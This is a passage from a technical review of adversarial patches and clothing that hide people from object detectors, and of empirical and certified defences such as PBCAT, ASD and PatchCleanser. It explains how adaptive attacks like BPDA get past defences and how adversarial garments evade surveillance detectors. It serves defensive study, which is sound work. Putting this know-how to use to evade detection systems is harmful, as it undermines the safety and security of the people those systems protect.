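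The AdvTexture patch computed on YOLOv2 is an exception that supports this conclusion. It does not look natural, but it differed strongly from the other artificial patches and got past NAPGuard more easily, with an AP of 47.48 compared with 72.87 for the T-SEA patch on the same detector. Jing and colleagues also found that SAC, which was trained on patches that looked like noise, located every noise patch, but for five of six natural-looking designs it located at most 1.33% of the patches.

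The same happens with classifiers that only detect whether a picture contains a patch. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, the best classifiers were about 99% accurate on patches they had trained on. When classifiers were trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best average accuracy was 80% on COCO pictures and 77% on ImageNet.

Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own, more varied collection, and AP rose by an average of 15.09 points over seven attacks. A single rise of 67 points, for SAC, greatly increases that average, and the median rise is 8 points. For five of the attacks, the training data seems to have contained the test patches on other photographs, so those gains do not show that the defences can handle new patches.

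The better evidence comes from two attacks that Zheng and colleagues left out of the training data. The table gives the AP before and after retraining:

| Defence | Adversarial cloak | Adversarial T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 → 71.29 | 34.27 → 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29 → 22.36 | 8.19 → 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 → 73.16 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

More varied data clearly helped against these older patterns, but the choice of data also matters. When the researchers retrained NAPGuard on APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches, its AP on the same two attacks fell by about 8 and 9 points.

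### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues used a phone to photograph 30 printed patches under different light levels, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres and from many angles. Defences that had done well on pasted patches generally did well on these photos too. They were weakest when the camera was within 30 degrees of a frontal view, where AP was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles.

PAD was the exception because it removed the printed patches but often mistook people for patches and blacked them out too, so several defences with lower digital scores did better. This error is especially serious in a surveillance system because the defence itself hides the person.

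The change from pasted to printed patches may explain part of PAD's decline. A pasted patch has been compressed differently from the photograph around it, and PAD uses this difference to find the patch. A camera records a printed patch together with the rest of the scene, so the difference largely disappears. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this clue is weaker in physical tests. PAD then depends more on the mismatch between a region and its surroundings, and a person in front of a plain wall can also look like a mismatch.

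Jing and colleagues got a better result in their own test with printed patches, where PAD beat SAC and Jedi on 1,100 photographs. They selected photographs in which the attacks worked relatively well and compared only these three defences. Their result does not rule out the errors that Zheng and colleagues saw.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker usually relies on gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Many defences contain a step that blocks this calculation. The output of a threshold, for instance, stays the same for most small changes and then jumps.

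Since 2018, attackers have been able to get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the picture through the real defence but calculates the gradient as if the defence had left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate, but often accurate enough to guide the search.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS in this way and reported that it lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 18%. Even in 2025, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated in their survey that LGS resists BPDA better than other defences against patches. But Liu and colleagues had already found that it gave a detector hardly any protection. They used Faster R-CNN and patches of 100 by 100 pixels:

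| Defence | AP, attacker ignores the defence | AP, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| LGS | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 45.0 | 44.0 |

The two tests of LGS used different models and different definitions of a successful attack. Naseer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier reported one particular wrong label, whereas Liu and colleagues counted any damage to the detections. Going unnoticed is an easier goal for an attacker than forcing a particular wrong label.

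SAC seemed to resist the attack in the same test, mainly because its segmentation network had trained against patterns designed to fool it. Without that training and the step that completes squares, AP under the adaptive attack was only 18.7. Yet SAC was among the defences that adaptive attacks easily bypassed in the benchmark, even though Zheng and colleagues copied the attack from SAC's own paper. They do not explain the contradiction. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues tested a single noisy square in each picture, while the benchmark has a smoother patch on every person.

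PAD remained largely unaffected, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the complexity of Segment Anything. However, their attack only made the patch more similar to its surroundings. It did not try to fool Segment Anything, because they considered the model's gradients untraceable. Segment Anything is a neural network, so an attacker could probably calculate gradients through most of it and approximate the rest, as BPDA does. Until somebody tries this, PAD's resistance is weak evidence of security.

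### STRAP-ViT, a defence inside the transformer

Most of the defences in the benchmark alter the image before it reaches the detector. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, March 2026) instead alters the tokens inside a ViT classifier, and it needs no additional training of the model.

STRAP-ViT acts after the model has turned the image squares into tokens, but before the first attention layer. It applies the softmax function to each token's vector, which gives a set of weights p. It then compares p with q, the average of such sets at the same position in clean pictures. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

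JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is again the entropy, or uncertainty. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. For a token with only two numbers, p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5) give a divergence of 0.10. STRAP-ViT ranks the tokens, of which there are about 196, by the square root of this value and selects the K most unusual ones, where K is between 2 and 8.

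It then applies one, two or three operations to the selected tokens, in random order. One limits the length of each token's vector, another shrinks and shifts the vector, and the third applies a softmax, which evens out extreme values. This is meant to destroy any information the patch has put into these tokens before attention can spread it.

Without an attack, the defence lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet only from 80.5% to 80.1%. The table gives its accuracy under three patch attacks:

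| Attack | 40 × 40 pixels, no defence | 40 × 40 pixels, STRAP-ViT | 50 × 50 pixels, no defence | 50 × 50 pixels, STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch | 3.6% | 78.8% | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LaVAN | 7.4% | 79.2% | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA | 31.9% | 77.2% | 12.9% | 76.1% |

The results for DINOv2, a ViT pre-trained without labels, are similar. These scores are very good, but errors in the paper make them less reliable. It gives one accuracy as 100.3%, and three rows for an attack with several patches repeat the GDPA results exactly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also write that changing half of a patch is enough and illustrate this with two tokens, but two tokens contain 512 pixels, less than a third of the 1,600 in a 40-by-40 patch.

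The defender also has to choose K in advance. In tests, the researchers set K to four tokens for two or three patches and eight for four or five. An operator would not know how many patches to expect, and a high K damages ordinary pictures.

STRAP-ViT's designers tested it against their own adaptive attack. They searched for patches whose divergence stayed below the highest value in a clean picture and which still worked after the random operations. They report that accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. They describe this test in two paragraphs, with no table and no details of the model, patch size or number of pictures, so it is impossible to judge how hard they tried to break the defence. They tested only classifiers and pasted patches, so the method would need new tests in a detector with a ViT backbone.

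### Whether randomness and blocked gradients protect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose random operations to make adaptive attacks extremely difficult. Zheng and colleagues attribute DIFFender's relative resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model. But an attacker can average over a defence's random choices, just as a maker of printed patches averages over angles and distances. STRAP-ViT can combine and order its three operations in only 15 ways, although it can also vary their strength.

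Averaging mainly slows the search. With 100 random draws per step, the random error in the gradient falls to a tenth, but the search takes about 100 times as long. For DIFFender, which needs 12 seconds per picture, 1,000 such steps would take two weeks on one machine, not counting the gradient calculations. That would deter a casual attacker, but somebody who prints a patch has to do the search only once and can divide it among many machines.

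A defence protects for longer if a pattern has to become weaker to pass it. Zheng and colleagues think this is true of Jedi and Zmask, because a patch with less irregular detail, or one that activates the network less, also misleads the detector less. Those two defences also had some of the lowest scores before anybody adapted attacks to them, so their scores had less room to fall. The limit on divergence in STRAP-ViT may work the same way, but the published test combines it with the random operations. To separate the two, researchers could fix the random choices and reveal them to the attacker. If accuracy then collapsed, the randomness had only made the attacker's search harder.

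Randomness could still help with video, even against an attacker who has averaged over the random choices. A defence that makes new random choices for every frame would tend to fail in scattered frames. If each frame had an independent 50% chance of failure, a tracker that needs three detections in a row would get them after 14 frames on average. A defence without randomness could keep failing while the view hardly changes.

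## Nine defended detectors against one set of clothes

The benchmark of eleven defences used only patches, which cover a limited part of the body. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences against a patterned shirt and trousers, and all nine failed. The same group at Tsinghua University has also developed two defences meant to work against both clothing and patches. One, PBCAT, trains the detector on attacked pictures, and the other, from April 2026, looks for unusual contrast.

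### A patch one and a half times as wide

Zhang and colleagues began with one defence, feature norm clipping (FNC). A convolutional network computes a feature vector for each position in the picture, and the vectors over an adversarial patch tend to be unusually long. FNC caps their length so that they cannot overwhelm the vectors from the rest of the picture. Because it assumes nothing about the patch's size, it should work for patches of any size.

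To test this, they attacked Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, with the 2019 patch. The patch is normally a fifth as wide as the diagonal of the person's box, so it covers 10% of a box 50 pixels wide and 100 high. They enlarged it in steps to 1.5 times that width, at which it covers 22.5% of the same box. They kept the pattern's resolution the same, so enlarging the patch did not add values for the search to adjust.

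At the normal patch size, the detector had an AP of 37.30 without a defence and at least 53.01 with FNC, even against an adaptive patch. With larger patches, AP stayed above 60 if the attacker ignored FNC but dropped quickly if the attacker accounted for it. At 1.5 times the normal width, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one when each faced a patch computed on that detector.

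Carrying a board that large past a camera would look odd. A shirt and trousers cover even more of the body and attract less attention, so Zhang and colleagues turned to clothing.

### Simulated clothes

Four of the nine defences, LGS, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard, were also in the benchmark. The fifth was FNC. IDBD looks for areas with dense detail and sharp changes in brightness. APE finds patches by the unusual features they produce inside the network, then limits those features. UDF surrounds each picture with a border trained to counteract patches. The ninth is a detector adversarially trained on faint changes to the whole image, up to 4/255 per pixel.

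The Texture3D attack uses AdvCaT's rendering method but is not limited to camouflage, so the program can give any point of the fabric any colour. During the search, the program shifts the print slightly at random, because a printed shirt never sits on a real body exactly as it does on the 3D model.

In simulation, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52 for people in a random texture and 0.03 for people in an adversarial one. The same adversarial texture reduced seven of the defended detectors to an AP of 5.32 or less, although the attacker had not designed it to counter their defences. The detector with FNC kept an AP of 7.59, and the adversarially trained detector kept 62.65. Zhang and colleagues then computed a new texture against each of these two, which reduced their APs to 0.91 and 5.97. The results for FCOS, another convolutional detector, were similar, and no defence kept an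 AP above 6.74.

Even without an attack, SAC lowered the AP for people wearing the random texture from 88.52 to 48.46, presumably because it misidentified harmless prints as patches and masked out the wearers.

A pattern made for one defended detector was often weaker against another. The pattern made for the adversarially trained detector left the detector with FNC at an AP of 22.30 and the one with Jedi at 24.18. To make one pattern that would work against all nine, Zhang and colleagues therefore used three models at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC.

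### The same clothes on real people

The patterns were printed and tailored into shirts and trousers. Two people wore each set, standing 4 metres from the camera and turning around. The table compares patterns computed on the undefended detector with patterns computed on the three models. A good defence has a high AP and a low ASR.

| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Simulated AP, clothes for undefended detector | Simulated AP, clothes for three models | Worn ASR, clothes for undefended detector | Worn ASR, clothes for three models |
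|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.19 | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 62.65 | 11.08 | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 1.72 | 0.76 | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| UDF | 1.51 | 1.65 | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 0.87 | 1.19 | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 5.32 | 17.24 | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE | 0.05 | 0.36 | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| SAC | 0.43 | 0.60 | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 0.02 | 0.60 | 96.09% | 96.09% |
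| FNC | 7.59 | 3.71 | 95.31% | 98.44% |

The clothes computed on three models hid their wearers from each defended detector in at least 64.84% of frames. For these and all the other clothes in the test, the rates with SAC and NAPGuard were the same as with no defence, apparently because the two defences detected nothing to cover.

The adversarially trained detector missed 5.47% of wearers when the clothes were computed on the undefended detector, but 76.56% when the attacker had a copy of the trained model and computed the clothes on it alone. An operator who uses such a model and keeps it private may therefore be fairly safe from an attacker who has only the public version.

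Simulation poorly predicted how the defences would rank on real clothes. In simulation, Jedi had the highest AP against the clothes for three models, but it ranked fifth when people wore them. LGS and IDBD were almost useless in simulation against the clothes for the undefended detector, but they stopped about three quarters of the attacks when people wore those clothes.

The clothes for three models succeeded more than 80% of the time when seen from the front, whatever the defence. The defences worked best when the wearer was seen from the side. With most defences, the attack weakened as the wearer moved away, but its success rate averaged over all angles stayed above 20% at every distance. The adversarially trained detector did not benefit from distance, probably because it is worse at detecting small objects.

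The physical test was small. Its rates are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames. The two wearers were both in their twenties and at least 178 cm tall, and neither wore a random print as a control. Zhang and colleagues also used the IoU threshold of 0.5. That threshold had greatly inflated the results for AdvTexture but not for AdvCaT, which uses the same rendering method as these clothes.

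The attacker also knew a lot about the detectors. They computed the clothes on two of the defended models and had the Faster R-CNN that the other seven defences all protected. One set of clothes therefore beat nine versions of one convolutional detector, and it might do much worse against nine unrelated systems.

### Adversarial training as a contest

Adversarial training was the best of the nine defences in the worn test, although this detector had met only faint noise in training, and no patches or clothes. The method solves two nested problems:

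min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

The inner problem is the attack, which searches within the limit ε for the change δ that maximizes the detector's error L. The outer problem is to adjust the detector's parameters θ to reduce that error. Training alternates between the two.

Early results for detectors were too optimistic. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested a model whose designers had reported an AP of 41.5 under attack. AP fell to 0.7 when the attack used smaller steps under the same limit on total change.

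Detectors did better when they started from a backbone that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. On a standard dataset with 20 object classes, this raised the AP of Faster R-CNN from 19.0 to 32.2 under attack and from 58.5 to 69.7 without an attack, compared with 80.4 without an attack after ordinary training. To save time, the training method used each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the detector.

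Adversarial training reduces accuracy most for small objects. On unattacked COCO images, Faster R-CNN lost 38% of its AP for small objects and 23% for large ones after adversarial training. People far from a surveillance camera appear as small objects, so tests on large, clear pedestrians understate the accuracy an operator would lose.

Adversarial training also works best against attacks like those used in training. *AdROD* (2026) reports that, in tests for self-driving cars, a detector trained on patches on people was noticeably worse at resisting semi-transparent patterns on stop signs than one trained on patches on stop signs.

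### PBCAT, patches combined with faint noise

Training on very large patches, the obvious way to prepare a detector for adversarial clothing, worked badly. When Li's team doubled the width of the training patches in one version of PBCAT, AP against AdvTexture fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that such large patches leave too little of the object visible for the detector to learn from.

PBCAT instead combines strong changes in a small area with faint changes everywhere:

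δ = M · δ_p + δ_g

Here δ_p is the patch, δ_g is the change to the whole image, and M is a mask that keeps only part of the patch. For about half of the labelled objects, the program places a patch at a random position inside the object's box and divides it into 64 squares. It calculates how strongly each square affects the detector's error and keeps the top 32. Pixels in those squares can change by up to 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, and pixels elsewhere by at most 4/255.

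The table shows the AP of Faster R-CNN after different kinds of training. In each case, the researchers computed the attacks in simulation with full access to the trained detector.

| Changes in the training pictures | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes to the whole image | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Complete patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Complete patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
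| Selected squares and faint changes (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone did not help, even against patches. Adding complete patches to the faint changes improved the result against the 2019 patch but made the detector weaker against both kinds of clothing. Most of PBCAT's advantage against clothing therefore comes from how it selects the squares. When the program chose half of them at random, AP against AdvTexture was only 14.2.

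Without an attack, PBCAT's AP was 95.4 on pictures of pedestrians, compared with 96.2 after ordinary training, and 92.5 on rendered people, compared with 86.4. Li's team acknowledge a slight loss of accuracy in general but give no score for unattacked COCO pictures, where Li, Chen and Hu had found a large loss. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, ten hours more than with faint changes alone. PBCAT does not alter the detector's structure, so the detector should run at its usual speed.

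They also trained DN-DETR, a transformer detector with a convolutional backbone. PBCAT raised its AP from 2.4 to 56.3 against the 2019 patch and from 2.8 to 56.8 against AdvCaT, but only from 0.3 to 16.8 against AdvTexture. Training on faint changes alone left it with an AP near zero against either kind of clothing. The protection evidently depends on the detector as well as the attack.

Adversarial training is not yet a practical option for YOLO models, the most widely used family of detectors. PBCAT has not been tried on them because it needs an adversarially trained backbone, and none was available. The April 2026 defence paper later adversarially trained YOLOv8 with faint changes, but the model's own backbone lost so much accuracy that it was replaced with a ResNet-50. Even then, the detector had an AP of only 66.25 on unattacked pedestrians, compared with 95.96 for Faster R-CNN.

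Li's team tested the PBCAT detector on real garments using four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. It found the wearers in most frames, but the team give no count, and the makers of the clothes had not designed the patterns to fool PBCAT. The team argue that simulated tests are sufficient because attacks usually get weaker in the physical world. That is reasonable for estimating the size of the threat, but Jedi's fall from first place to fifth is a reason to test each defence on real cloth.

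### Looking for contrast at several scales

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared adversarial patterns with ordinary parts of photographs. The patterns had much stronger contrast at nearly every scale, from single pixels to broad blotches. The paper's defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), measures this contrast with a wavelet transform and blurs the areas where it is too high.

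The transform divides a grey version of the picture into blocks of two by two pixels. If a and b are the upper pixels and c and d the lower ones, it computes

A = (a + b + c + d)/2

D_h = (b + d − a − c)/2

D_v = (c + d − a − b)/2

D_d = (a + d − b − c)/2

A is twice the average brightness of the block. The other three values measure the contrast between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals. In an evenly coloured block, all three are zero. In a chequerboard block with a = d = 0.8 and b = c = 0.2, D_d is 0.6.

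The A values form a picture half as wide and half as high, and ASD repeats the calculation on it. The second round compares areas within blocks of 4 by 4 original pixels, and the third within blocks of 8 by 8. An ordinary frequency analysis can show that a picture contains strong contrast at some scale, but not where. When the researchers replaced the wavelets with this kind of analysis, AP against the 2019 patch fell from 88.00 to about 55.

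At coarse scales, ASD can treat a distant person's outline as part of a pattern and blur the whole person. It therefore runs the detector on the original picture and on three blurred versions, made with one, two and three rounds of the calculation, and merges the resulting boxes.

### Results against attackers who know about ASD

An attacker can get past ASD with a low-contrast pattern. Zhang, Chang and colleagues therefore combined it with the adversarially trained detector of Li, Chen and Hu, which resists faint changes. The table gives AP in simulation under adaptive attacks:

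| Faster R-CNN | No attack | 2019 patch | Adversarial T-shirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.21 | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary training and ASD | 96.34 | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Adversarial training | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Adversarial training and ASD | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Against AdvTexture, the combination did much better than expected from the two separate gains. A pattern needs strong contrast to fool the adversarially trained detector, but that contrast makes it easier for ASD to find. AdvCaT, which uses a few muted colours, benefits least from contrast and was the hardest for the combination to stop.

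The researchers tried three adaptive attacks with the 2019 patch. One calculated gradients through the whole defence, another also penalised high wavelet values, and a third kept the pattern within a narrow brightness range. The narrow range worked best against ASD alone, cutting AP to 58.78. The penalty worked best against the combination but still left AP at 88.00. Most defences in the benchmark faced less serious attempts to break them.

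The mathematical argument for the combination is weaker than the test evidence. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no wavelet value in round i changes by more than 2^i · ε. This means that a faint pattern can change wavelet values only slightly. They conclude the reverse, that a pattern with low wavelet values must also be faint, which the proof does not show. A large area of one bright colour can differ greatly from what was there before, yet its contrast values are zero everywhere except at the edge. Whether an attacker can build an effective pattern mainly from such areas would have to be tested.

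They report that the combination beats earlier defences by an average of 21.73 points over the four attacks, but they did not compare it with PBCAT. Both papers tested the same adversarially trained detector and got nearly the same scores for it, so their results can be roughly compared. ASD with adversarial training scores about ten points higher than PBCAT against the 2019 patch and AdvTexture, and about two points lower against AdvCaT. Combining ASD with a detector trained by PBCAT might work better than either, but the researchers did not test this.

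AP on unattacked COCO images reportedly fell by only 2.5 points, from 37.4 to 34.9. Li, Chen and Hu had measured an AP of 29.9 for an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with the same backbone, so the 2.5-point drop probably leaves out the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

ASD also increased the processing time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds, which is too slow to process every frame at 25 frames per second. A version that runs the detector only once needed 23.3 milliseconds, but its AP against the 2019 patch was 78.91 instead of 88.00.

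### What neither defence has faced

PBCAT and ASD were tested in simulation against AdvTexture and AdvCaT patterns computed to defeat them. Neither paper includes Texture3D, the attack that broke the nine defences. Texture3D is less restricted because its pattern does not have to repeat or resemble camouflage. It left an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with an AP of 5.97, whereas AdvTexture left one with about 30 and AdvCaT with about 40. Zhang, Chang and colleagues write that no unconstrained clothing attack exists, although the first author had used Texture3D the year before.

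No one in these studies has worn clothes computed to defeat PBCAT or ASD. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested ASD on 192 frames of people in AdvTexture clothes and 192 of people in AdvCaT clothes, both designed against undefended detectors. ASD combined with adversarial training scored an AP of 100 on both sets, but adversarial training alone scored 99.01 on AdvTexture and 100 on AdvCaT. ASD alone scored 85.94 and 18.95. The test confirms that adversarial training works against an attacker who does not expect it, but adversarial training's scores were too close to 100 to show much about what ASD adds.

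ASD was the only defence tried on a detector with a ViT backbone, RF-DETR, which Robinson and colleagues built on DINOv2. The detector had ordinary training. Against the 2019 patch, ASD raised its AP from 72.74 to 89.24. Without a defence, RF-DETR did far better than Faster R-CNN, which had an AP of 36.99 under the same type of attack. RF-DETR is also newer and differs in its training and detection head, so the ViT backbone may not be the reason. The researchers report no results for RF-DETR against clothing.

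Adversarial training should be possible for such detectors, since adversarially trained ViT classifiers already exist and could serve as backbones. But YOLOv8's large loss of accuracy under this training is a reason to measure accuracy on ordinary footage, especially of distant people, before relying on the defense.

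## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

PBCAT and ASD held up against the attacks their designers tried, but a better attack could still break them, as happened with LGS. A certified defence removes this uncertainty for some pictures, because its proof covers every pattern within stated limits, including untried ones. The defences below all assume the attacker can change only the part of the picture covered by an adversarial patch.

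The proof holds for only some pictures, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and the proof covers. If an attack stays within the limits the proof assumes, accuracy on the test pictures cannot fall below this figure, though it may well be higher.

### Voting over narrow bands

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) builds on a method that Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020 with convolutional networks. The method makes many copies of a picture and hides everything in each copy except a narrow vertical band. A classifier labels every copy, and the most common label is the answer. A band can start at any column, and one that runs past the right edge continues on the left, so a picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 copies.

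The guarantee comes from counting the bands that a patch can touch. Take a band b columns wide and a patch m columns wide whose left edge is at column p. The band touches the patch if it starts anywhere between column p − b + 1, where its last column just reaches the patch, and column p + m − 1, where its first column still overlaps it. The number of such starting positions is

Δ = m + b − 1

All other copies are the same as they would be without the attack, so their votes cannot change. In the worst case, every band that touches the patch had voted for the leading label, and the attacker moves all these votes to the runner-up. The leader loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ. The result is therefore safe if

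n₁ > n₂ + 2Δ

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the first and second label.

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of the picture. With bands of 19 columns, it can touch 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. Each changed vote can reduce the margin by two, so the margin must exceed 100 of the 224 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the leader needs at least 163 to be safe. If the losing votes are scattered over many labels, 125 is enough as long as no other label has more than 24.

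This argument does not depend on the attacker's skill or knowledge of the defence, or on the height of the patch. A strip 32 pixels wide that runs from the top of the picture to the bottom touches no more bands than a square of the same width, so the same proof covers it. But the width is limited, because at 94 pixels Δ is 112 and the margin would have to exceed 224, which even a unanimous vote cannot provide.

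### Why a vision transformer suits this method

More than 90% of the picture is hidden in each copy. A convolutional network still has to process the hidden area, and its filters mix hidden pixels with visible ones near the edge of the band. A ViT can drop the tokens that contain nothing visible. A band 19 pixels wide touches only two or three of the 14 columns of tokens, which leaves 28 or 42 tokens out of 196. Each remaining token keeps its position vector, so the model still has its location in the picture. With 28 tokens, attention compares 784 pairs instead of 38,416.

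Salman and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet and the time needed for a batch of 1,024 pictures:

| Classifier | Width of band | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | – | 76.1% | – | 0.67 s |
| ViT-B, ordinary | – | 81.8% | – | 0.95 s |
| ResNet-50, voting | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S, voting | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
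| ViT-B, voting | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B, voting | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |
| ViT-B, voting, fewer bands | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

ViT-S and ResNet-50 are similar in size. ViT-S is 3.8 points more accurate without voting and 12 points more accurate with it. Most of the 12-point lead must come from how well ViT-S handles hidden areas, not from its higher accuracy without voting. This is one of the few cases where a ViT has a clear security advantage over a convolutional network, though only in a defence built to use that advantage.

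Widening the band to 37 columns raises Δ to 68, so the margin must exceed 136 votes. Certified accuracy still stayed almost the same, presumably because a wider band shows more of the object, so the model labels more copies correctly.

The version in the last row uses only every tenth band, which makes the method about ten times as fast. It takes about 3 milliseconds per picture when a graphics card processes a large batch, a little over three times as long as the ordinary ViT-B. Its certified accuracy is 36.9% whether the patch covers 1% or 2% of the picture, probably because the two patches, 23 and 32 pixels wide, can each touch five of the remaining bands.

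Training can recover most of the accuracy lost on unattacked pictures. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) taught a ViT to fill in hidden parts of a picture in three stages. It first reconstructed the whole picture from about 60% of it, then 60% from 30%, and finally 30% from a single band. With bands of 37 columns, their ViT-B reached an accuracy of 78.58% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 41.70% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. For another 37% of all pictures, the model's label is correct but not guaranteed.

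### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser, from 2021, hides only a small area of the picture at a time, whereas voting discards nearly all of it in each copy. The masks must be placed so that any patch of the expected size lies completely under at least one of them. For example, if the masks are 70 pixels wide and the patch is at most 32, the masks can start 38 pixels apart. A picture 224 pixels wide then needs six masks in each direction, or 36 in total.

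In the procedure described in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the program labels the picture without a mask and then once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If a masked copy gets a different label, the program adds each mask in turn to that copy as a second mask, and accepts the copy's label if no second mask changes it. If no copy passes this test, the program returns the label of the unmasked picture.

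The theorem is that no single patch can change the answer if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. (Pairs include the same mask twice, so the label must also be correct under every single mask.)

Suppose the picture shows a bus and a patch changes the label to "dog". One of the masks covers the whole patch, so the copy with that mask is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, and the classifier labels it "bus". Because this label differs from "dog", the copy goes to the second round, where a second mask is added. Every copy in that round is identical to the clean picture with the same two masks, so the classifier always answers "bus" and the program accepts that label.

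The attacker also cannot get a wrong label through the second round. A mask that misses the patch may leave a copy labelled "cat", but one of the second masks will cover the patch, and the result will again be identical to the clean picture with two masks. The classifier labels it "bus", so "cat" fails the test. If the patch did not change the label of the unmasked picture, the wrong copies also fail and the program returns "bus".

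With ViT-B/16, PatchCleanser correctly classifies 83.9% of unattacked ImageNet pictures, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Its certified accuracy is 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and also cites a version with better training that reached 64.9%. The gain over voting is large because two masks leave most of the picture visible. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 53.0%, so a ViT helps this method too, even without dropping tokens.

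In the example with 36 masks, checking the certificate takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each single mask and one for each of the 630 pairs. Ordinary use takes fewer runs, since a picture needs no second round if the classifier gives the same label to all 36 copies with one mask. Users of PatchCleanser must also know the largest possible patch size in advance, because a mask cannot completely cover a patch larger than itself.

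### CertMask and an unproved step

Lyu and colleagues designed CertMask, published in November 2025, to remove the second round. Its masks overlap more, so that every possible patch lies completely under exactly k of them (k is 6 in the main tests). If all the masked copies get the same label, the program returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that one. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

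CertMask relies on the idea that a successful patch changes the label of every copy of the image in which it is visible. Only the k copies that hide the patch then keep the correct label, so the program can recognise that label by the number of copies that have it. With a ViT on ImageNet, CertMask is 84.5% accurate without an attack. Its reported certified accuracy for a patch covering 2% of the image is 75.5%, which is 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

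But the attacker can succeed by changing only some of the copies. Suppose there are 100 masks and six of them cover the patch. If the attacker finds a pattern that changes exactly six of the other 94 copies from "bus" to "dog", then "bus" has 94 votes, "dog" has six, and the rule returns "dog". Such a pattern may be hard to find, because the patch looks the same in all the copies that show it, but a certificate has to rule it out. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks cover a patch and how many masks that takes, and none of them proves that the rule for choosing the label is safe. Without such a proof, the 75.5% is not a guarantee in the sense that PatchCleanser's 62.1% is.

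The promised reduction in computation also depends on mask size. For a 32-pixel patch, Lyu and colleagues used masks 48 pixels wide, for which their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies per picture, more than the 666 in the PatchCleanser example. With 70-pixel masks the formula gives 216, but larger masks hide more of the object. Reported certified accuracy fell from about 76% to 62% as the masks grew from 40 to 120 pixels.

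### Pictures that may already contain a patch

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images and shows whether adding a patch could have changed the predicted label. A running system may receive images that already contain a patch, and its operator wants to know whether the label for a given image can be trusted.

When a patch has changed a picture's label, PatchCleanser may still return the correct label, but it can never certify it, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues prove. To be certified, a picture must keep its label under every pair of masks. A successfully attacked picture fails this test because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label.

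MRCert, from October 2026, solves this by using up to four masks. It relies on the fact that an attacked picture and its clean original differ only inside the patch, so a patch attack on the attacked picture could produce the original. If the program can show that no patch added to the picture it has received could change the answer, then the clean original would get the same answer.

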